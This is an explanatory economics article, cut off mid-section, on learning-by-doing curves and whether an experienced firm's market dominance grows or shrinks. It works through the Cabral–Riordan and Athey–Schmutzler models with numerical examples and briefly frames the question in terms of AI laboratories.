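# Learning by doing and growing market dominance, from manufacturing to AI research

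## What is a learning curve, and what does it mean for a leader's dominance to increase?

A learning curve describes how a firm's unit cost falls as its cumulative experience grows. Engineers first documented it in aircraft factories before the Second World War, and economists later built it into models of competition. A firm that has made more units than its rival can make the next one more cheaply, so it can charge less, win more customers and gain still more experience. In some models, the leader therefore gets further ahead, while in others the firm behind catches up. The disagreement is partly about how firms set prices and partly about what "ahead" means.

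The question now arises for AI laboratories because their own AI systems do a growing share of their research, so a laboratory with better systems may build the next ones faster. If this works like experience in a factory, a small head start could grow into a large one, or it could disappear, as some of the models predict.

### Wright's aircraft curve

The classic source on the learning curve is a 1936 article by T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of Boeing's wartime bomber production, Wright plotted the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. The curve fell steeply at first and then flattened. On logarithmic axes it looked like a straight line, which means that cost fell by the same percentage each time the number of planes doubled. Wright had little data,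 with one series ending before the 150th plane and another before the 40th.

The air force had apparently noticed the pattern earlier. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, dates the first observation to 1925 and gives the rule that later studies of aircraft assembly found. The fourth plane took 80% as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth.

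That 80% is the progress ratio: unit cost after experience doubles, as a share of unit cost before. A ratio of 0.80 means a 20% fall per doubling. A lower ratio means a steeper curve, which is easy to get backwards. With ρ for the progress ratio and c(n) for the cost of the nth unit, the formula is

c(n) = c(1) × n^(log₂ ρ)

Raising 2 to the exponent log₂ ρ gives ρ, so doubling n multiplies cost by ρ. When ρ is below 1, the exponent is negative and cost falls as n rises.

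With a progress ratio of 0.85, the exponent is about −0.2345. If the first unit costs 10, the second costs 8.50, the fourth about 7.23, the eighth about 6.14 and the fifteenth about 5.30. More than half of the saving between the first unit and the fifteenth is made by the fourth, and going from the fourteenth to the fifteenth saves only 0.09.

Most estimates of the progress ratio lie between 0.7 and 0.95. At 0.7 the fifteenth unit would cost about 2.48, and at 0.95 about 8.18. Hirschmann attributes the spread to differences in how much of the work is hand assembly. The curve is steeper where that share is larger, because the learning comes mostly from people rather than machines.

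Learning-curve figures from different studies can measure different costs. According to a 1967 thesis, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's curve described the cumulative average labour cost, the average over all planes built so far, whereas the formula above describes the cost of the latest unit. If the average over the first fifteen units is 5.30, the fifteenth unit alone costs only about 4.09, almost a quarter less, because the average still includes the expensive early units. After the first few units, both costs fall at nearly the same percentage rate, so the progress ratio hardly depends on which one a study uses.

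### Is it really learning?

Wright listed several causes for the fall in cost. Workers became more proficient and faced fewer disruptive changes, the time spent setting up machines was spread over more planes, and better tooling and standard procedures let the factory use less skilled labour. Mishina points out that this list closely matches Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in a pin factory. But Smith was explaining the benefits of large-scale operations, which depend on how much a factory makes per day rather than how much it has made in total.

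Thompson (2012) makes this argument more strongly in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, noting that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Only one of Wright's explanations is unambiguously about an organization learning, and the others fit ordinary economies of scale just as well. Thompson accepts that the fall of unit cost with cumulative output is among the best-documented regularities in economics, but thinks there is too little direct evidence to infer from it an organizational learning curve with large consequences for strategy.

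The difference between learning and economies of scale matters a lot to a firm with a head start. The firm keeps its know-how from past production when sales dip, at least for a while, and a newcomer has to build up its own. Economies of scale come from running a big factory today, so a rival with enough money can get them by building one. Mishina explains that the two are hard to separate with statistics alone, because cumulative output is the running total of output per period, and in most of the data both rose while cost fell.

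A third possibility is that cost falls over time as engineers think about the process, regardless of how much the firm produces. A laggard that keeps its engineers at work would then improve about as fast as the leader, and extra sales would give neither firm an advantage.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that people have often read the relationship as causal and used it to set policy, arguing that if a government supports production of a technology, the industry will move down its learning curve until it can compete. Models of learning and dominance make the same causal assumption about a single firm, that one more sale today lowers its cost tomorrow. Without that effect, a firm that sold at a loss to gain experience would just lose money.

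### The bottom of the curve

Taken literally, the formula implies that the decline never stops. The Boston Consulting Group, which built its business on the idea, asserted in 1968 that the decline continues "without limit" (quoted in Thompson). Hirschmann also thought managers were too quick to see a plateau. At one refinery, maintenance labour appeared to have levelled off by 1956, but the 1958 figure was back on the earlier trend.

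Theorists often assume that a firm reaches the bottom of its learning curve after some number of units, and that more experience then no longer cuts its cost. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, the best-known model of the subject, give special attention to a case in which a firm reaches the bottom after just two sales.

Once the leader reaches the bottom of the learning curve, its cost stops falling while the laggard's continues to fall. Suppose costs in the earlier example stop falling after the fifteenth unit. The leader has made 15 units and has a cost of 5.30, while the laggard has made 5 and has a cost of 6.86. After each sells ten more, both have a cost of 5.30, so the leader has no cost advantage even though it has made 25 units to the laggard's 15. If the curve had no bottom, the leader's cost would have dropped to about 4.70,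 and its advantage would have shrunk from 1.56 to 0.60 instead of disappearing.

So even if costs can keep falling forever, a fixed lead in experience gives a shrinking relative cost advantage as both firms sell more. The relative cost of two firms on the same curve depends on the ratio of their experience. A leader with three times the laggard's experience has a unit cost about 77% as high, whether the totals are 15 and 5 or 1,500 and 500. To keep that advantage, it has to win three of every four new sales. If it wins a smaller majority, its relative cost advantage will shrink. If costs have a floor, the advantage will eventually shrink even if the leader keeps winning three in four, provided that the laggard keeps selling.

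### What "dominance" can mean

The leader is the firm with more experience, and the laggard is the firm with less. An increase in the leader's dominance can mean at least four things, which don't always happen together: the leader charges less than the laggard, its market share rises, its cost advantage widens, or the laggard leaves the market.

Cabral and Riordan define two kinds of dominance by the odds of winning the next customer. In their model, two firms sell differentiated products, which buyers don't regard as perfect substitutes. Buyers arrive one at a time, and the firms set prices without knowing exactly what each buyer wants, so a lower price makes a sale more likely but doesn't guarantee it. One of the two kinds, increasing dominance, means that the leader is more likely than the laggard to win the next sale. Because the products are otherwise evenly matched, this happens exactly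 when the leader sets the lower price.

Their other concept is called "increasing increasing dominance". It means that the leader's chance of winning the next sale rises as its lead grows, because the price gap in its favour widens. For example, a leader that wins with probability 55% when it is one sale ahead and 60% when it is two ahead has increasing increasing dominance, at least over those two steps. If its chance stayed at 55% however far ahead it was, there would be only increasing dominance.

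Market share needs a separate definition. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) studies a broader class of models that covers learning by doing, patent races and spending on better or cheaper products. It defines weak increasing dominance as leading firms investing more than lagging ones in improving their position. In a learning-by-doing market, a firm invests by selling more today than would maximize today's profit, to gain experience. Weak increasing dominance there is the same as increasing dominance, or nearly the same. Strong increasing dominance adds the condition that the leader's market share rises over time.

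These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the leader wins 15 of the first 20 sales and 6 of the next 10, with the same curve as before (first unit cost of 10, progress ratio of 0.85, no minimum cost).

| | After 20 sales | After 30 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold by leader and laggard | 15 and 5 | 21 and 9 |
| Leader's lead in units | 10 | 12 |
| Leader's share of the latest batch of sales | 75% | 60% |
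| Cost of the leader's latest unit | 5.30 | 4.90 |
| Cost of the laggard's latest unit | 6.86 | 5.97 |
| Cost gap | about 1.6 | about 1.1 |

If winning 6 of the last 10 sales reflects the leader's true odds, it was more likely than the laggard to win each of those sales, so increasing dominance holds. Its lead in units also grew. But its market share fell, so strong increasing dominance does not hold, and the cost gap shrank by about a third because the laggard was on the steeper part of the curve.

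Market growth is another reason Athey and Schmutzler give for why a leader can invest more and still lose share. Suppose the leader sells 60 units a year and the laggard sells 40. Both get cheaper, and new customers buy 22 units from the leader and 20 from the laggard. The leader gained more sales, but its share falls from 60% to about 58%. Its share is safer in a market where each firm gains customers mostly from the other.

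The laggard's exit is a separate outcome that depends on whether the laggard can cover its costs. A firm with a small cost disadvantage may quit if it has to pay a large sum every year to stay open. Customers who prefer a firm's product may keep it in business despite a large cost disadvantage. Cabral and Riordan model exit by adding fixed costs that a firm can avoid by leaving, and they use this to derive a theory of predatory pricing.

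### Pricing with an eye to the future

All of this depends on the prices the firms choose, and with a learning curve, today's price affects tomorrow's costs. Economists usually look for a Markov-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that depend only on the current state (here, each firm's experience) and are best replies to each other from every state.

In the example above, the state after 20 sales is the pair (15, 5). A strategy sets a price for every possible pair, including pairs the firms may never reach. "Markov" means that only the pair matters, so the leader charges the same price at (15, 5) whether it won its sales early or late. "Perfect" means that each firm's strategy must be its best reply from every pair onward, which rules out empty threats. For example, a leader might threaten to give its product away for years if the laggard ever cuts its price. This threat cannot be part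 of the equilibrium if carrying it out would hurt the leader.

In this kind of model, a firm that wins a sale today changes the state, and so influences the price its rival will set tomorrow. Athey and Schmutzler compare this with a setting in which each firm fixes its whole investment plan at the outset, and so cannot influence its rival in this way. They also warn that there are typically several equilibria when competition has no end date, so a learning curve alone may not determine who ends up ahead.

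A firm weighs future profit by its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit next period. At 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 now, and a profit of 100 ten periods away is worth about 35. A firm with a discount factor of zero is myopic and sets its price to maximize today's profit alone. The factor is closer to 1 when periods are shorter. With interest at 5% a year, it is about 0.95 for a firm that makes one sale a year and above 0.99 for one that makes a sale every month.

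Athey and Schmutzler find that weak increasing dominance is most likely to hold when firms are myopic or fairly impatient, and can fail when they are patient enough. A patient leader will give up more profit today to stay in front, but the laggard is patient too and often has more left to learn. In the example, the laggard's sixth unit would cost 0.29 less than its fifth, while the leader's sixteenth would cost only 0.08 less than its fifteenth.

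In Cabral and Riordan's model, a discount factor that is either low enough or high enough guarantees increasing increasing dominance. In between, there is no general guarantee, and they construct examples in which neither form of dominance holds, even when learning ends after two sales.

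## When does the experienced firm undercut its rival, and when does the laggard's pricing close the gap?

The leader's lower cost lets it charge a lower price than the laggard. But winning the next sale would usually cut the laggard's cost by more than it would cut the leader's, which gives the laggard a reason to accept a thinner margin. Whether the leader undercuts the laggard depends on which effect is larger, and Cabral and Riordan's model captures both in one pricing formula.

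### The set-up

The two firms sell differentiated products and know how tastes vary across buyers, but not what the current buyer prefers. Each period, one buyer arrives and buys one unit from one of the firms. The firm that makes the sale moves one step down its learning curve, and the other stays where it was.

In the basic model, firms never lose know-how and have no fixed costs they could avoid by leaving the market. One unit is sold each period whatever the prices are, so a price cut takes business from the rival but doesn't enlarge the market. This matters a lot for who benefits from learning.

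### The pricing rule

Let c be a firm's cost for the next unit, p its price and P its chance of winning the sale at that price. Let W be the firm's value next period if it wins, meaning all the profit it can expect from then on, discounted. Let L be its value if the rival wins, and δ the discount factor. A firm that charges p can expect

P × (p − c) + δ × [P × W + (1 − P) × L]

Collecting the terms that contain P gives

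P × [p − (c − δ(W − L))] + δL

The last term doesn't depend on the price. The rest is the one-period profit of a firm whose unit cost is c − δ(W − L) instead of c. So a firm that looks ahead sets its price exactly as a myopic firm would if its cost were lower by δ(W − L). The difference W − L is the prize, and the best price is

p = c − δ(W − L) + markup

The markup is whatever a myopic firm would add, and it depends on how easily buyers switch. The examples below use logit demand, a standard formula for the chance of winning:

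P = 1 / (1 + e^((p − q)/s))

Here q is the rival's price, and s measures how much tastes vary. With s = 1, each firm has a 50% chance of winning when prices are equal, and a firm that charges 1 less than its rival wins 73% of the time. Under logit demand, a firm's markup is s/(1 − P), where P is its chance of winning. With s = 1, the markup is 2 at even odds, and it rises with P.

For example, a firm with a cost of 10, a discounted prize of 1.43 and an even chance of winning charges 10 − 1.43 + 2 = 10.57. A myopic firm in the same position would charge 12.

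The prize combines two motives, both measured against what the firm would be worth if nobody made the sale and the state stayed as it is. The gain from that value to W is the advantage-building motive, which is the firm's desire to get the experience for itself. The drop from that value to L is the advantage-denying motive, which is its desire to keep the rival from getting it. A firm at the bottom of its learning curve has no advantage left to build, but it can still want to slow its rival's learning.

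Both firms use the same rule, so the one with the lower cost after subtracting its discounted prize sets the lower price. The leader undercuts the laggard when

cost gap > δ × (laggard's prize − leader's prize)

The right-hand side has a simple interpretation. Because one firm's win is the other's loss, the laggard's prize minus the leader's prize equals the two firms' combined value after a laggard's win minus their combined value after a leader's win. The laggard therefore has the larger prize if the firms earn more in total when they are evenly matched, and the leader has the larger prize if they earn more in total when one is well ahead.

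### What Cabral and Riordan prove

The model has exactly one Markov-perfect equilibrium, even though the game has no end date. The equilibrium is symmetric, so a firm's price depends only on its own experience and its rival's. Neither firm can get ahead merely because everyone expects it to, and a given learning curve, set of tastes and discount factor lead to one prediction.

The theorems on dominance guarantee increasing increasing dominance when firms are either impatient enough or patient enough. Ordinary increasing dominance then follows from symmetry. Two firms with equal experience each win half the time, so if a firm's chance of winning rises with its lead, a firm that is ahead must win more than half the time.

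As δ approaches zero, the discounted prizes vanish and only costs matter. The leader has lower costs, and each further sale it makes widens the gap until the leader reaches the bottom of its learning curve. The leader's edge is more surprising when firms are patient, because prizes matter most then and the laggard often has the larger one. The worked example below shows how the leader can still keep an edge, and how small that edge can be. At intermediate discount factors, the leader can lose its edge altogether, as in Cabral and Riordan's examples with neither kind of dominance.

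### An illustration with a single step

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Cabral and Riordan. A firm's unit cost falls from 10 to 8.5 after its first sale and then stays there. Demand is logit with a scale of 1. The interest rate is 5% per period, so the discount factor is 1/1.05, or about 0.952.

Once both firms have made a sale, neither has anything left to learn, so both charge 8.5 + 2 = 10.50. Each wins half the time and makes an expected profit of 1 per period. The discounted value of that profit over all periods is 21.

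Suppose that one firm has made its sale and the other has not. If both were myopic, the leader would charge 11.13 and the laggard 11.61, and the leader would win about 62% of the time. The leader would pass on only part of its cost advantage of 1.5 and keep the rest as extra margin.

If the firms look ahead, the prices almost meet:

| | Unit cost | Prize | Price | Chance of winning | Firm's value |
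|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has sold | 10 | 1.50 | 10.57 | 50% | 19.64 |
| One has sold: leader | 8.5 | 0.07 | 10.50 | 52% | 21.07 |
| One has sold: laggard | 10 | 1.43 | 10.57 | 48% | 19.57 |
| Both have sold | 8.5 | 0 | 10.50 | 50% | 21.00 |

The laggard's prize is about twenty times the leader's. After discounting, the prize lowers the laggard's price by 1.36 and the leader's by only 0.07. The leader, whose cost is 1.5 lower, therefore charges only 0.07 less than the laggard and makes about 52% of sales.

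The leader has nothing left to learn, so its prize is entirely advantage-denying, which means it wants to delay the laggard from catching up. The laggard's prize is entirely advantage-building. The leader's cost is already as low as it can go, so the laggard loses nothing when the leader makes another sale.

The rearranged formula shows why the laggard's prize is so much bigger. At the best price, a firm's value equals its chance of winning times its markup, plus the discounted value of losing. The first term, the ordinary profit, is what a myopic firm would earn at those odds. It is 1 at even odds, 1.073 for this leader and 0.932 for this laggard, so both firms are about 0.07 from the even level.

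If the leader loses the next sale, the firms are level, so its lead is worth one period of extra ordinary profit, or 0.07. If the laggard loses, it stays behind for as long as it keeps losing, so its shortfall of about 0.07 recurs every period. A flow that lasts forever is worth 21 times its amount in one period, which brings the laggard's total shortfall to 1.43.

The laggard has a 48% chance of winning each sale, so it doesn't expect to be behind forever. But winning a sale early lowers its margin, and at the best price this loss offsets the benefit of winning, so the laggard's value is the same as if it collected the ordinary profit and kept losing.

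But the laggard can't completely close the price gap. If the two prices were equal, the laggard would win half the sales at the ordinary markup while still behind, so it would be worth as much as a firm that had already caught up. It would then have no prize to gain and no reason to price below its usual level, and because its cost is higher, it would charge more than the leader. So in this one-step example the leader has the lower price at any discount factor, and increasing dominance always holds.

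The leader's chance of winning falls as firms become more patient. It is 61% with a discount factor of 0.5, close to the myopic case, 57% at 0.8, 52% at 0.952 and 50.4% at 0.99. A discount factor of 0.5 would be far too low for a firm that makes a sale every month, so the figures near 50% apply to most firms that borrow at normal interest rates. For these firms, increasing dominance holds but is very weak.

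The result is less extreme when the products are closer substitutes. If the scale of tastes is 0.25 instead of 1, a myopic leader wins 82% of sales and a forward-looking one 58%. In the forward-looking case, the price gap is still only about 0.08, but buyers respond more to small differences. The laggard charges 9.08 for a unit that costs it 10 to make.

### A second step

With a single step, a leader has by definition finished learning, so it takes a second step for the leader and the laggard both to have more to learn. Suppose that the first three units cost 10, 8.50 and 7.73, as on the previous section's curve with a progress ratio of 0.85, and that cost then stops falling. Everything else is as in the first illustration.

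| Units sold by leader and laggard | Leader's cost | Laggard's cost | Leader's price | Laggard's price | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.87 | 9.87 | 50% |
| 1 and 0 | 8.50 | 10 | 9.77 | 9.88 | 52.7% |
| 1 and 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 9.77 | 9.77 | 50% |
| 2 and 0 | 7.73 | 10 | 9.74 | 9.88 | 53.6% |
| 2 and 1 | 7.73 | 8.50 | 9.73 | 9.77 | 50.9% |
| 2 and 2 | 7.73 | 7.73 | 9.73 | 9.73 | 50% |

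The leader has a higher chance when it is two sales ahead than when it is one ahead, so this example has increasing increasing dominance. The leader's chance also depends on where the firms are on the curve. A one-sale lead gives it a 52.7% chance at the top of the curve and a 50.9% chance further down.

At the start, when neither firm has experience, both charge 9.87 for a unit that costs 10 because experience is valuable to them. Neither is trying to drive the other out, and in this version of the model neither could. A low price is therefore weak evidence of predatory intent. Cabral and Riordan found in *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* (1997) that pricing below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient for predation.

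When the leader has sold one unit and the laggard none, the leader's prize is 0.89 and the laggard's is 2.12. The discounted difference is 1.17, which offsets most of the cost gap of 1.5 but leaves the leader with an effective advantage of 0.33. Increasing dominance would fail only if the discounted difference between the prizes exceeded the cost gap.

Under logit demand, the laggard's pricing doesn't close the gap even when the first sale teaches a firm very little and so gives the leader almost no cost advantage. Suppose the first sale leaves cost at 10 and the second lowers it to 8.5. A firm with one sale then has the same cost as a firm with none, but it still wins 51.8% of the time because it has the larger prize, 1.58 against 1.35. Its next sale brings the whole saving at once, while the laggard would need two sales to get it.

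So a second step doesn't by itself remove the leader's advantage, and the laggard isn't always keener to win the sale. The examples in which Cabral and Riordan find neither kind of dominance must have a state in which the laggard's extra prize outweighs the cost gap. Whether it does depends on patience, the size of each step and the spread of tastes, and logit demand is only one way to describe tastes. The small but positive advantages in the tables above are therefore not a general law.

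### Why the firms would rather not learn

In the one-step illustration, the chance to cut costs by 15% through learning leaves both firms worse off. Each firm is worth about 19.6 at the start. Without learning, both firms' costs would stay at 10 forever, and each would charge 12, make an expected profit of 1 per period and be worth 21.

Most of the loss comes from the one low-margin sale that each firm has to make before its cost falls. A firm without experience charges about 10.57 for a unit that costs 10 to make, so its margin is about 0.57 instead of the usual 2. Once both firms have made that sale, their costs and prices are both 1.5 lower, and the margin is back to 2. Buyers therefore get the savings from learning that the firms paid for. They get most of those savings early, since the first buyer pays 10.57 instead of 12, before either firm has reduced its cost.

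In present value, buyers gain about 31.4 and the two firms together lose about 2.7, so society gains about 28.6. Cabral and Riordan prove a general version of this result, that learning hurts the firms even though it benefits society whenever their model has "increasing increasing dominance".

The logic is the same as for the laggard's prize. A firm's value at the start equals its ordinary profit today plus the discounted value of losing today's sale. The value of losing equals the next period's ordinary profit plus the discounted value of losing again, and so on. One can therefore calculate the firm's starting value as if it lost every sale and collected only its ordinary profit each period. Under increasing increasing dominance, a firm that keeps losing becomes less likely to win as its rival's lead grows, so its ordinary profit falls below 1, the amount it would get each period without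 learning. In the illustration, it gets 1 in the first period and 0.932 in each later one, for a discounted total of 19.6.

None of this makes it sensible for a single firm to refuse to learn. The same illustration with one firm unable to learn gives these values for a firm at the start:

| | Rival can't learn | Rival can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Firm can't learn | 21.0 | 12.9 |
| Firm can learn | 32.7 | 19.6 |

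A firm is much better off if it can learn, whether or not its rival can. A firm that is the only one on a learning curve does very well, with a value of 32.7. When both firms are on the same curve, each cuts its price to get the experience first. They face a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm prefers to be able to learn, but both would be better off if neither could.

The table also suggests when the result would not hold in a real industry. A firm whose rival can't follow it down the learning curve, for example because the rival lacks a key input, is in the bottom left cell rather than the bottom right. The model also fixes the number of buyers, so lower prices attract no new customers and the firms can't make up in volume what they lose in margin. If a 12% lower price doubled the size of the market, both firms might well be better off with the learning curve.

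### Why the laggard still reaches the bottom

In this model, a leader that wins more than half of all sales doesn't end up with the whole market, as long as each firm always has some chance of making the next sale. Logit demand guarantees that chance, because however large the price gap is, some buyers like the more expensive product enough to pay for it.

In the one-step illustration, the laggard has a 48% chance of winning each sale until it succeeds. It takes an average of 2.07 buyers to make its first sale, compared with 2 if the odds were even. The chance that it still has no sale after ten more buyers is about 0.1%. Once it makes a sale, its cost matches the leader's at 8.5, so prices are equal and the odds return to even. The leader keeps the profit it has already made but has no other advantage left.

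A myopic leader has a larger advantage, but that doesn't last either. The laggard then wins 38% of the time and needs 2.6 buyers on average to win one, so increasing dominance slows it by about half a sale. Forward-looking pricing helps the laggard catch up faster, but the laggard would catch up even without it.

The same argument works for longer learning curves. Suppose cost stops falling after the fifteenth unit and the laggard has made five, so it needs ten more sales. If its chance of winning each buyer never falls below 40%, it will need at most 25 buyers on average to make those sales. If the minimum is 10%, it will need at most 100. The laggard still catches up eventually with a probability of 100%, but in the second case the leader could earn higher profits for a long time first, and a firm that discounts the future may care mostly about that period.

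So the lead can disappear even if increasing dominance holds in every state where one firm is ahead. In the long run, the firms split the market evenly, whichever one made the first sale.

To close the gap, the laggard has to stay in business long enough and keep what it has learned. A large enough fixed cost could make it leave before it reaches the bottom of the learning curve, and if firms can forget, even a firm that has reached the bottom may not stay there.

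## Which general conditions make a lead grow or shrink?

Cabral and Riordan's guarantees apply to two firms that compete on price for one buyer at a time. Many industries have more than two firms, and in some the firms choose how much to produce rather than what to charge. Athey and Schmutzler look for conditions that cover all these cases. In their framework, each firm has a position, such as the cost reduction it has achieved so far, and decides each period how much to invest in improving it. The lead tends to grow if the firm with the better position invests more than its rivals.

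### Four conditions

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and its price is 100 minus their total output. The leader's unit cost is 40 and the laggard's is 50. Each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit this period, given the other's output. A firm with cost c and a rival with cost d then produces

output = (100 − 2c + d) / 3

The leader makes about 23.3 units and the laggard 13.3, and the price is 63.3. In this market, each firm's margin equals its output, so its profit is its output squared, which is 544 for the leader and 178 for the laggard.

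Cutting unit cost by 1 would raise the leader's profit by about 32 but the laggard's by only 18, because the laggard has fewer units to save on. The leader would gain less, about 27, if the laggard's cost were already down to 40. So a further cost cut is more valuable to a firm when its own cost is already low and its rival's is still high.

Athey and Schmutzler turn this into four conditions. Let a be a firm's investment, Y its position, π its profit before the cost of investing, and k that cost. The subscript i stands for the firm and j for any rival.

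| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| A rival's investment lowers the return on a firm's own investment | ∂²πᵢ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ ≤ 0 |
| A rival's better position lowers that return | ∂²πᵢ/∂aᵢ∂Yⱼ ≤ 0 |
| A firm's own better position raises that return | ∂²πᵢ/∂aᵢ∂Yᵢ ≥ 0 |
| Investing doesn't cost leaders much more | ∂²k/∂aᵢ∂Yᵢ ≤ ∂²πᵢ/∂aᵢ∂Yᵢ |

Economists call investments "strategic substitutes" when one firm's investment lowers the return on another's. If firms are myopic and all four conditions hold, a firm invests at least as much as any firm behind it, a property called weak increasing dominance.

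The conditions on profit hold in many textbook models, including price and quantity competition between differentiated products with linear demand. The cost condition fails more easily. It holds if lowering unit cost by 1 costs the same from any starting point. It fails if, for example, a new process would give any firm a unit cost of 35, whatever its cost was before, because the same spending then saves the leader 5 per unit and the laggard 15. Athey and Schmutzler (1999), in *Innovation and the Emergence of Market Dominance*, an earlier version of their paper, note that many models of patent races have this feature, though the laggard's advantage must be large to outweigh the other forces. They also point out that leads do reverse in practice. IBM lost its early lead in mainframe computers to entrants in the 1960s and 1970s, despite strong network effects.

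### Swapping two firms

The proof swaps the positions of two firms. Suppose the old leader gets the laggard's cost of 50, the old laggard gets the leader's cost of 40, and nothing else changes. The old leader now has less reason to invest, because its own position is worse and its rival's is better. The old laggard has more reason to invest. With strategic substitutes, these changes reinforce each other, since the old laggard's extra investment discourages the old leader further. The swap therefore can't raise the old leader's investment.

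But the old leader is now where the laggard was before the swap, so it invests what the laggard used to invest. The laggard was therefore investing no more than the leader.

This argument holds only if the firms are interchangeable, differing only in their positions. Three or more shops along a street aren't interchangeable, because a price cut next door hurts a shop more than one at the far end. The argument also assumes a single equilibrium between the two firms, given what the others do. If there are several, it shows only that in one of them the leader invests at least as much as the other firm.

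Swapping two firms' positions is especially useful when there are three or more firms, because the others still face the same set of rivals and have no reason to change what they do. If the leader's position improved without a swap, a second firm might cut back so much that a third expanded, and the effect would be hard to predict.

Price competition needs a separate proof because investments are no longer strategic substitutes. The "investment" here is a price cut, and a firm usually responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price. Athey and Schmutzler show that a myopic leader still sets a price no higher than the laggard's if the other three conditions hold and each firm's profit has a single peak as its own price varies.

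### Learning by doing

In a learning-by-doing market where firms choose quantities, a firm invests in lower future costs by producing more now. A myopic leader produces more than the laggard because its lower cost lets it earn more on each extra unit. In the example, it makes 1.75 times as many units.

Even so, the cost gap widens only if each unit cuts the laggard's cost by less than 1.75 times as much as it cuts the leader's. If both firms are on the earlier curve with a progress ratio of 0.85, costs of 40 and 50 mean that the leader has about 2.6 times the laggard's experience. The next unit then cuts the laggard's cost by about 3.2 times as much as the leader's, so the gap narrows. With a progress ratio of 0.7, at the steep end of the usual range, it cuts the laggard's cost by about 1.9 times as much, so the gap still narrows.

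For a firm that looks ahead, an extra unit today has an additional value:

discount factor × profit gained next period per unit of cost saved × cost saved per extra unit made today

The same cost reduction adds more profit for the leader, which expects to sell more next period. But if the learning curve is flattening, producing an extra unit lowers the laggard's cost by more. Athey and Schmutzler find that the leader still produces more than the laggard if the curve is roughly straight or firms are impatient enough. If the curve flattens sharply and firms are patient, the leader may not produce more.

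Suppose the market lasts two periods and the discount factor is 0.9. In one case, each unit made today lowers either firm's cost next period by 0.10. In the other, the leader has reached the bottom of its curve at 40, while each unit the laggard makes saves it 0.45.

| Cost saved per unit (leader, laggard) | Firms | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Cost gap next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
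| 0.10, 0.10 | Myopic | 23.3 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| 0.10, 0.10 | Forward-looking | 24.8 | 13.4 | 11.1 |
| 0, 0.45 | Myopic | 23.3 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| 0, 0.45 | Forward-looking | 19.8 | 20.3 | 0.9 |

When both firms learn at the same rate, looking ahead helps the leader slightly. When only the laggard has anything left to learn, looking ahead leads it to produce more than the leader even though its cost is 10 higher, so weak increasing dominance fails. The laggard never quite overcame the leader's edge in the previous section's one-step example. It does here partly because it has only one period to learn in and can't delay.

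### Patience and a third firm

Athey and Schmutzler find that looking ahead strengthens the leader's tendency to invest more if every firm commits to a full investment plan at the outset, and so can't influence its rivals' later choices. The same holds for two firms that adjust their investment as they go, if profits and investment costs are quadratic and the game has a fixed end. Each firm's best investment is then a linear function of both firms' positions.

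This result can fail when there is a third firm. Suppose that firms A, B and C compete, and B improves its position. This directly lowers A's return on investment, but it may also lead C to invest less in the future, which raises A's return. If A is patient enough, the indirect effect can be larger, so B's progress encourages A to invest. The swapping argument relies on a rival's progress discouraging investment. A similar problem can arise with only two firms if their responses aren't linear.

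The four conditions therefore no longer guarantee that the leader invests more, though this does not show that the laggard will catch up. Athey and Schmutzler consider their results most relevant when firms are impatient or have to plan their investments far in advance. One of their examples is research that needs large capital spending or specialized laboratories.

### Why investing more may not raise the leader's share

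A leader that invests more can still lose market share if the market grows. In the quantity example, the leader starts with 63.6% of sales. If the leader's cost falls by 10.5 and the laggard's by 9.5, the cost gap widens from 10 to 11, but the leader's share falls to 62.7%.

Athey and Schmutzler derive a test for growing dominance. If all firms improve by the same amount and this enlarges the market, the leader's sales must grow by at least the same percentage as the whole market. With linear demand and two interchangeable firms, each firm gets half of the growth, which is less than the leader's existing share, so the leader fails the test. The test is easier to pass when firms improve through advertising, which often takes customers from rivals, than when they cut costs and demand is elastic. In Cabral and Riordan's model, the number of buyers is fixed, so this problem doesn't arise.

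### Where the two firms earn more together

*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) compares the efforts of two competing firms when effort and luck determine how the gap between them changes. It finds that the gap tends to move in the direction that raises the firms' combined payoff. The logic is the same as for the prize in Cabral and Riordan's model.

Profit is one part of the combined payoff, and Budd and colleagues call its influence the joint-profit effect. In the quantity example, two firms with costs of 45 together earn 672, while firms with costs of 40 and 50 together earn 722. A wider gap around the same average cost therefore raises combined profit, which favours the leader.

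But an innovation can also change the average cost. Suppose only one firm can win the next innovation. The table gives one-period profits for a few cases, starting from costs of 40 and 50.

| What the winner gets | Type of competition | Combined profit if leader wins | Combined profit if laggard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cost cut of 5 | Quantity | 847 | 747 |
| A unit cost of 35 | Quantity | 847 | 881 |
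| A unit cost of 35 | Price, identical products | 750 | 300 |

The leader has more to gain from winning a cost cut of 5, but the laggard has more to gain from winning a process that brings either firm's cost to 35, because its cost would fall three times as far. Under price competition with identical products, however, the leader has more to gain from the same process. If the leader wins, it can charge almost 50 for a unit that costs 35 to make. If the laggard wins, the firms have costs of 35 and 40, and competition pushes the price down to about 40. Athey and Schmutzler note that in an earlier patent-race model by Vickers, dominance also increases under price competition but not under quantity competition.

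The other part of the combined payoff is the cost of effort. If one firm gets so far ahead that there is nothing left to compete for, both can work less, and this saving may widen the gap toward that point. Budd and colleagues also find in simulations that patterns of effort can sustain themselves. For example, suppose both firms work hard when one is ahead and less hard when they are level. Being level then saves effort, which can give the laggard more reason to close the gap than the leader has to defend it. The laggard may then work harder than the leader, even if all the other effects favour the leader.

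### A lead that grows without higher joint profits

A leader can also pull away when the firms' combined profit does not depend on the size of the lead. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000; journal version 2002), Cabral assumes that two firms have fixed research budgets and choose only which line of research to follow.

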